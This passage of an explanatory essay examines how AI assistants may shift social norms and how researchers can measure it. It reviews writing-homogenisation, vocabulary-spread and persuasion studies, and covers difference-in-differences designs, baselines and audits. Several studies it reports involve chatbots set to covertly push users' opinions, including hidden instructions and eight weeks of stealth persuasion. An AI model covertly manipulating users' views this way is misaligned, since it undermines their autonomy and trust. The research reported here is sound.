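Most of the models were between image score and simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, which produced the most cooperation. But when people formed their own opinions of each other's reputations, cooperation under Llama's rule fell almost to zero. Two people who disagree about whether someone deserves help will also disagree about anyone who helps that person, so disagreements spread. Image score avoids this by ignoring the receiver's reputation, and cooperation under Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which was close to image score, stayed moderate in both settings.

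Telling a model to promote cooperation may not be enough for it to choose the right rule. When the researchers told several models to aim for as much cooperation as possible, the models moved towards image score, which is sensible if people disagree about reputations. Where people agree, image score leads to only about half as much help as stern judging.

Pires and colleagues make the strong assumption that everyone consults the same model and fully adopts its judgment (λ = 1 in the illustration above). They did not test whether real people would do so, and they suggest studying populations in which people use different models. The models they tested are also several generations old. Their calculation is still a reason to examine an assistant's judgments as well as its estimates, since a small difference in how it judges a refusal could matter a great deal if enough people followed it.

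### Don't newspapers, polls and teachers do the same?

People have always learned norms from sources that influence them, such as teachers who tell children what is polite and newspapers that report what the public thinks. Polls can also change the opinions they measure. In *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, Rothschild and Malhotra (2014) told 234 Americans what share of the public supported each of three policies, choosing each figure at random between 20 and 80 per cent. Raising the figure from 20 to 80 increased people's own support by about 8 points on average. Treated as a value of λ, this is 8 / 60, or about 0.13.

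The effect was largest for free trade, at 13.5 points. When the researchers analysed each policy separately, the effects for the other two were not clearly distinguishable from zero. They suggest that people had weaker views on free trade and were less sure what others thought about it. People probably also have weaker views on AI-drafted condolence letters and are less sure what others think of them. However, the researchers measured support immediately after people saw the figures, so the effect may not have lasted.

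Influence alone therefore doesn't make assistants a special case, as the objection says. The norm that would exist without them also isn't necessarily better. It may rest on a false belief about what others want, as with Saudi men's views on women's work, and an accurate report can then bring the norm closer to what people privately think. In such a case, counting the whole difference between n and u as harm would be a mistake.

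But the independent mistakes of many teachers largely cancel out, whereas if millions of people ask one assistant, its mistakes reach all of them. Using several assistants would help only a little, because different models make similar errors. Teachers share errors too, especially if they use the same textbook, so the difference is one of degree.

Qiu and colleagues draw a similar contrast with recommender systems, which choose posts or videos for each user and may divide people into separate groups. Developers mostly train language models on the preferences of all their users together, which could push everyone towards the same view. Personalising the models wouldn't necessarily help, because each user could then end up in their own echo chamber.

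An assistant's advice is also harder to challenge than a newspaper's poll. A good poll comes with a date and a sample size, and rival pollsters can repeat it. A user who receives a finished letter with a note about AI may not realise that the note is based on an estimate of a norm. Because an assistant, unlike a newspaper, can write people's condolence letters for them, it can change what they do without first changing what they believe.

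A developer can't avoid this influence by having the assistant decline to estimate norms. The assistant would still have to draft letters with or without a note, and its default would affect what readers come to expect.

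## Evidence that assistants shift norms, and how to detect it

An assistant that adds a note about AI to condolence letters, or leaves it out, directly changes the wording of those letters. The norm changes only if enough people in the group also change their opinions about such notes, or their beliefs about what others expect, in the same direction. They also have to act accordingly even when they write without the assistant. Researchers have strong evidence of changes in wording, mixed evidence on opinions and behaviour, and very little on beliefs about what others expect. None of the studies described below followed a norm through all these steps.

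### Wording

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and then write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen 65 of them saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Suggestions moved Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, but moved Americans' writing only 0.12 standard deviations closer to unaided Indian writing.

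Of the four tasks, the email to the boss comes closest to a question of manners. A simple program identified the writer's country for 83 per cent of the emails written without suggestions, but only 60 per cent of those written with them. The study measured only the texts, so it doesn't show that the Indian participants came to believe that bosses expect an American style. Nobody checked how they wrote the next day.

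A field study found the same convergence on a much larger scale. In 2023 the petition website Change.org introduced a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) estimates that access to the tool made the median petition 54 words (49 per cent) longer and made petitions 23 per cent more similar to one another. Readers did not respond any better, and the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, though the fall could be due to chance.

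An assistant's words can also spread into speech. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted conversation for words that ChatGPT uses more than people do, such as "delve". Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44 per cent more common in science and technology podcasts than expected from its earlier trend (95 per cent interval 22 to 63 per cent). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly.

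Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024. In the last six months of the data, which end in April 2026, the word was 15 per cent less common than its earlier trend implied. By then many people recognised it as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. "Boast" and "meticulous" remained more common. Customs that assistants spread could fade similarly. For example, people could drop a phrase of sympathy once it makes a letter look machine-written.

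Yakura and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot can directly change which words people use. In their experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 people noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

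### Stated opinions

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good or that it is bad. Those who saw suggestions were about twice as likely to argue for the assistant's side as those who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone.

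The effect on the posts was largest among the fastest writers, so some participants may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. But the effect was still substantial among people who took four to six minutes. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people who write with AI spend less time recalling their own ideas and more time judging and elaborating on the AI's, which could explain this.

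*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports two later experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Suggestions in favour of testing moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, including among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested text. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. The second experiment, with 1,097 people and four other topics, measured opinions weeks beforehand and again found a shift towards the assistant's side.

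These experiments measured opinions soon after a single writing task. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested longer, more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who first used a specially built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each member's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them ended with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

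The table compares the sizes of these effects but omits Williams-Ceci and colleagues' results, which Dolan reports on a different scale. The third row comes from a smaller test that Velez and colleagues ran before the eight weeks began.

| What participants did | Shift towards the assistant's side (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Wrote one post with one-sided suggestions | 0.19 to 0.22 |
| Had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income | 0.36 |
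| Discussed social media with a chatbot told to present it positively | 0.17, and 0.10 three weeks later |
| Used a chatbot for eight weeks that sometimes argued about basic income | 0.03 |

The eight weeks of persuasion had so little effect partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it. But when Velez and colleagues adjusted for the people who never received the arguments, the effect rose only to 0.07 standard deviations. Short remarks in conversations about something else may also persuade less. The relevant sentences totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive one.

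An assistant's influence on manners would differ in some ways. Someone who asks whether to add a note about AI has raised the subject and wants an answer. A drafting default affects every letter the assistant drafts, whether or not the user asks about it. But most people write few condolence letters, so a user may encounter that default only once in several years. The experiment therefore suggests that occasional remarks change opinions very little, but it didn't measure how much drafts and direct advice change norms.

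### Beliefs about others

An AI's advice could change what people believe about others even if it never mentions other people. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) points out that language models learn from text by many people, so users may treat an AI's advice as a better sign of what most people think and do than one person's advice. But norms come from human behaviour, so users might instead give a human adviser more weight. In the experiment, 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, earning more for reporting higher numbers. Most first read advice that encouraged either honesty or lying, written by a person or by GPT-J, a small language model.

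AI and human advice had similar effects on honesty, whether or not participants knew the source. But a change in honesty doesn't show that expectations changed. Someone who lied after reading such advice may have concluded that most people lie, or may just have welcomed the excuse.

Merely interacting with AI may not change people's expectations at all. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) tested this with a game about contributing to a group. It reports almost no difference between participants whose partners were labelled as AI and those whose partners were labelled as human, either in what they expected others to contribute or in how acceptable they found different contributions. However, the partners only played the game and gave no advice.

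*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) measured views about norms over a longer period. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing relationships with a chatbot. Afterwards they agreed more strongly that it is acceptable to seek friendship from chatbots (by 0.47 points on the rating scale) and to share intimate information with AI (by 0.74). These are personal normative beliefs, since the questions weren't about what other people think. Everyone used a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of using one from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

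The same study does allow a fair comparison between chatbots, because the researchers assigned them at random. People whose chatbot received summaries of their previous conversations ended up 0.22 points less favourable to seeking advice from chatbots than people whose chatbot had no memory. A developer's design choices can therefore affect what users consider acceptable, at least for a week.

AI can also change what readers believe about writers. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about politics with and without AI. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which were written with AI. On scales from 0 to 100, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when they had used AI. The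 writers could edit the AI's text but did so only 23 per cent of the time.

If most people wrote this way, readers might conclude that the public holds more extreme views than it does, which could produce pluralistic ignorance. The study doesn't establish this, because readers judged individual writers, not the population. Researchers could test it by showing people many AI-assisted texts and asking them to guess the distribution of public opinion.

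### Behaviour

Evidence that assistants change behaviour is mixed. In Leib and colleagues' experiment, advice to lie made people more dishonest, but advice to be honest had no effect. Röttger and colleagues gave readers 20p each to keep or entrust to the writer of a paragraph, and readers entrusted about 1.6p more when the writer had used AI. But *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people donated about the same amount whether they had discussed the decision with an AI, discussed it with a person or received no advice. Participants still judged the AI more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, so developers can't treat users' praise for an AI's advice as evidence that they will follow it.

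A change in wording or opinion during one session therefore doesn't show that a norm has changed. Suppose a user accepts a letter without a note and then tells a researcher that such notes are unnecessary. A month later the user may have forgotten the conversation, still believe that colleagues expect a note, and add one to avoid offending them. Even if the user's expectations have changed permanently, the office norm stays the same until enough colleagues' expectations change too. To show that an assistant has changed a norm, researchers need to repeatedly measure private opinions, both kinds of expectation, and behaviour across the whole group, including people who don't use the assistant.

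### Randomising what users are told

Norms change for many reasons, so researchers also need to know what would have happened without the assistant. The most reliable way to find out is to vary its answers at random. Suppose a developer has survey figures showing that 30 per cent of office workers object to the undisclosed use of AI to write letters, but that people think 60 per cent do. Among consenting users who ask about such letters, a random half receive both figures and the rest receive accurate advice without figures. Two months later, a polling company asks both groups what they think and what they believe their colleagues think.

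The difference between the groups' answers shows the effect on users but not the effect on colleagues who read their letters. The developer can include that effect by randomising whole offices, but this requires more people because colleagues tend to think alike. By the calculation used earlier for several ratings from one person, 1,000 employees in 50 offices of 20 provide only about as much information as 345 unrelated people if colleagues' answers correlate at 0.1.

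Detecting small effects also requires large samples. A simple comparison of two equal groups would need about 27,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, the size that Velez and colleagues found. Recording people's views beforehand reduces this number considerably, because researchers can then measure each person's change instead of comparing people who differed from the start. A null result from a few hundred users would be weak evidence that an assistant with hundreds of millions of users has no effect.

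### Delayed access and staggered launches

When a developer can't or won't randomise access, researchers can compare people who get it at different times, as long as the timing doesn't depend on the people themselves. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) compares households that had started using ChatGPT with households that hadn't yet, but acknowledges that changing needs could affect both when a household adopts ChatGPT and how it searches the web. The paper therefore also uses a date that households couldn't choose, 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search function to people without accounts. Changing circumstances would also be a problem when studying norms, because someone who starts using an assistant after changing jobs also has new colleagues.

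Change.org, for example, staggered the launch of its drafting tool, giving writers in the United States, Britain and Canada full access eleven weeks before writers in Australia. Corpus and colleagues first checked that petitions in all four countries had followed similar trends before the launch. They excluded 26 weeks when the company was testing the tool on some users, because they couldn't tell who had access. They attributed the difference that appeared during the eleven weeks to the tool.

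This method is called difference-in-differences. The figures below are from an invented example in which an assistant adds a note about AI to condolence letters by default. The assistant launches in one region a year before another, and half the people in the first region use it. Survey respondents say whether most colleagues would expect a note.

| Group | Before launch: yes | A year later: yes | Change |
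|---|---|---|---|
| First region, users | 40% | 54% | +14 |
| First region, non-users | 40% | 50% | +10 |
| First region, everyone | 40% | 52% | +12 |
| Second region, no access yet | 44% | 48% | +4 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the assistant with all 12 points in the first region. But expectations also rose by 4 points in the second region, which didn't have the assistant. If they would have risen by the same amount in the first region, the assistant's effect is

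(52 − 40) − (48 − 44) = 8 points.

The regions can start at different levels, but they have to be following the same trend. An earlier survey can help check this. If the figures a year before the launch were 36 and 40 per cent, both regions had been rising by 4 points a year, which supports the comparison. A shared trend still doesn't rule out a coincidence, such as a scandal over an AI-written letter that only the first region's newspapers covered. If the assistant launched in many regions on different dates, such a coincidence would be less likely to explain the result.

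With 1,000 respondents in each region in each year, the 8-point estimate has a standard error of about 3.1 points. The true effect could plausibly be from 2 to 14 points, and this range doesn't account for anything else that differed between the regions.

### When influence spreads to non-users

Comparing users with non-users in the first region would be easier because it needs no second region, but in the example it gives 14 − 10 = 4 points, half the correct answer for the region. The method assumes that the assistant doesn't affect non-users, but here they read users' letters and begin to expect notes themselves.

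If expectations would have risen by 4 points anyway, the assistant raised them by 10 points among users and by 6 among non-users. The comparison subtracts one effect from the other:

10 − 6 = 4.

The more an assistant's influence spreads from users to non-users, the more a comparison of the two groups underestimates it. If non-users' expectations had risen as much as users', the estimate would be zero even though the assistant had changed the norm for everyone. This is a particular problem for research on norms, because a norm consists largely of what people believe about one another.

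The assistant could also affect the second region through letters sent from the first. If those letters caused half of the second region's 4-point rise, expectations would have risen by only 2 points without the assistant, and its real effect in the first region would be 10 points instead of 8.

The bias can go the other way if non-users react against the assistant. Suppose the notes irritate them and lower their expectations by 3 points. Comparing users with non-users would then give 10 − (−3) = 13 points, which is more than the 10-point effect on users.

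Researchers can measure this spread by randomly assigning offices to give the assistant to none, a quarter or three-quarters of their staff. If people without access change more in offices where many colleagues have it, the influence is spreading. The survey should also include a question about who writes the letters people read, since many may come from outside the office.

Conversations between people may also spread an assistant's influence. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that talking to an opinionated chatbot made people more likely to change their initial opinion in a later online discussion with other people. In an illustrative computer model by Yakura and colleagues, a well-connected source that never changes its choice of word influences even people who have no direct contact with it.

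### Baselines from before wide use

Once almost everyone uses an assistant or reads what it writes, no unaffected group remains for comparison, and researchers have to rely on older records. Yakura and colleagues could do this because podcasts had been recording people's speech every month for years. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a synthetic control, which is a weighted combination of words it doesn't favour that followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. They also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released on each of 28 earlier dates, and found no comparable rise.

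Nobody has a monthly record of social norms. One of the better baselines is a January 2023 survey in which Americans rated 555 everyday scenarios, although ChatGPT was already two months old and had more than 100 million users. Repeating the survey would show which norms have changed since then. But with only one earlier measurement, it couldn't show whether those norms were already changing or whether assistants were responsible.

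Norms about AI itself have no proper baseline, because a norm about mentioning an assistant's help could hardly exist before people had assistants. The closest earlier norm might be the one about copying from a book of model letters. Surveys of non-users can partly make up for the missing baseline if they include questions about how often people read AI-assisted letters. But non-users are already unusual in some countries and will probably become more so, and any comparison has to allow for differences in age, occupation and attitudes to technology.

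### Safeguards and their costs

A developer doesn't need proof that its assistant has changed a norm before taking precautions. One of the easiest is to tell users the date, group and source of every estimate, as in the record for the condolence letter described earlier. This makes answers longer, and users may dismiss an old figure even when the norm hardly changes. It also doesn't work for drafts, because a survey date doesn't belong in a condolence letter.

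Experiments suggest that labels alone may have little effect. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment, warning people that the suggestions were biased, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the change in their opinions. In a separate group of 669 writers, Röttger and colleagues showed some a disclaimer about how AI changes the way readers see writers, but it had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. A dated figure gives users more specific information than a general warning, but none of these experiments tested one.

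An assistant can also report how opinion is divided. If it says that 30 per cent object and 70 per cent don't, the user learns that people disagree, whereas "most people don't mind" could make the minority seem negligible. This should make the assistant less likely to turn a narrow majority into a uniform custom. But a breakdown takes more effort to read, and it can weaken useful norms by showing people who break them how many others do too. In the study of American households described earlier, people who used little energy began to use more when they learned what their neighbours used.

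Independent measurement protects against errors that the developer can't see or has a reason to overlook. A statistical agency or university could survey a random sample, including non-users, and publish the results whether or not they match the assistant's estimates. Such a survey is expensive and has to exclude AI-written answers. Even a perfect survey measures the norm after the assistant has influenced it. To measure that influence, the developer would also need to withhold the estimates from a randomly chosen group of users or offices, even though the estimates might have helped them.

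Outsiders can check an assistant's answers more easily than its effects. Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits, which would detect when a chatbot starts to answer the same prompts differently. An auditor could make the same fifty requests for condolence letters every month and count how many of the letters include a note. But if the assistant adapts to each user's history, test accounts may not receive the letters that ordinary users do. The audit also wouldn't show whether readers' expectations had changed.

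If the assistant withholds an estimate, it avoids spreading a wrong figure but leaves users with their own guesses, which may be worse. A user who wrongly believes that most colleagues want a note will probably keep adding one. Withholding makes most sense when the only figure is old, the norm is changing quickly and many people would hear the same answer. The assistant could then explain what it doesn't know and suggest asking someone who knows the colleague. When writing a draft, it could ask whether the user wants a note instead of choosing a default, though that means one more question for someone who may be grieving too.

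Developers can also change how the assistant writes, but users may like the result less. Röttger and colleagues tried to stop AI from making writers seem more extreme. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position didn't work, but the effect fell by 55 per cent when the model produced several drafts and a trained program picked the one it predicted would distort the position least. However, writers then preferred the AI's text to their own in only 49 per cent of cases, down from 59 per cent, partly because the selected drafts also made them seem less clear and less confident. A company that competes for users has little reason to make this change unless its competitors do the same.
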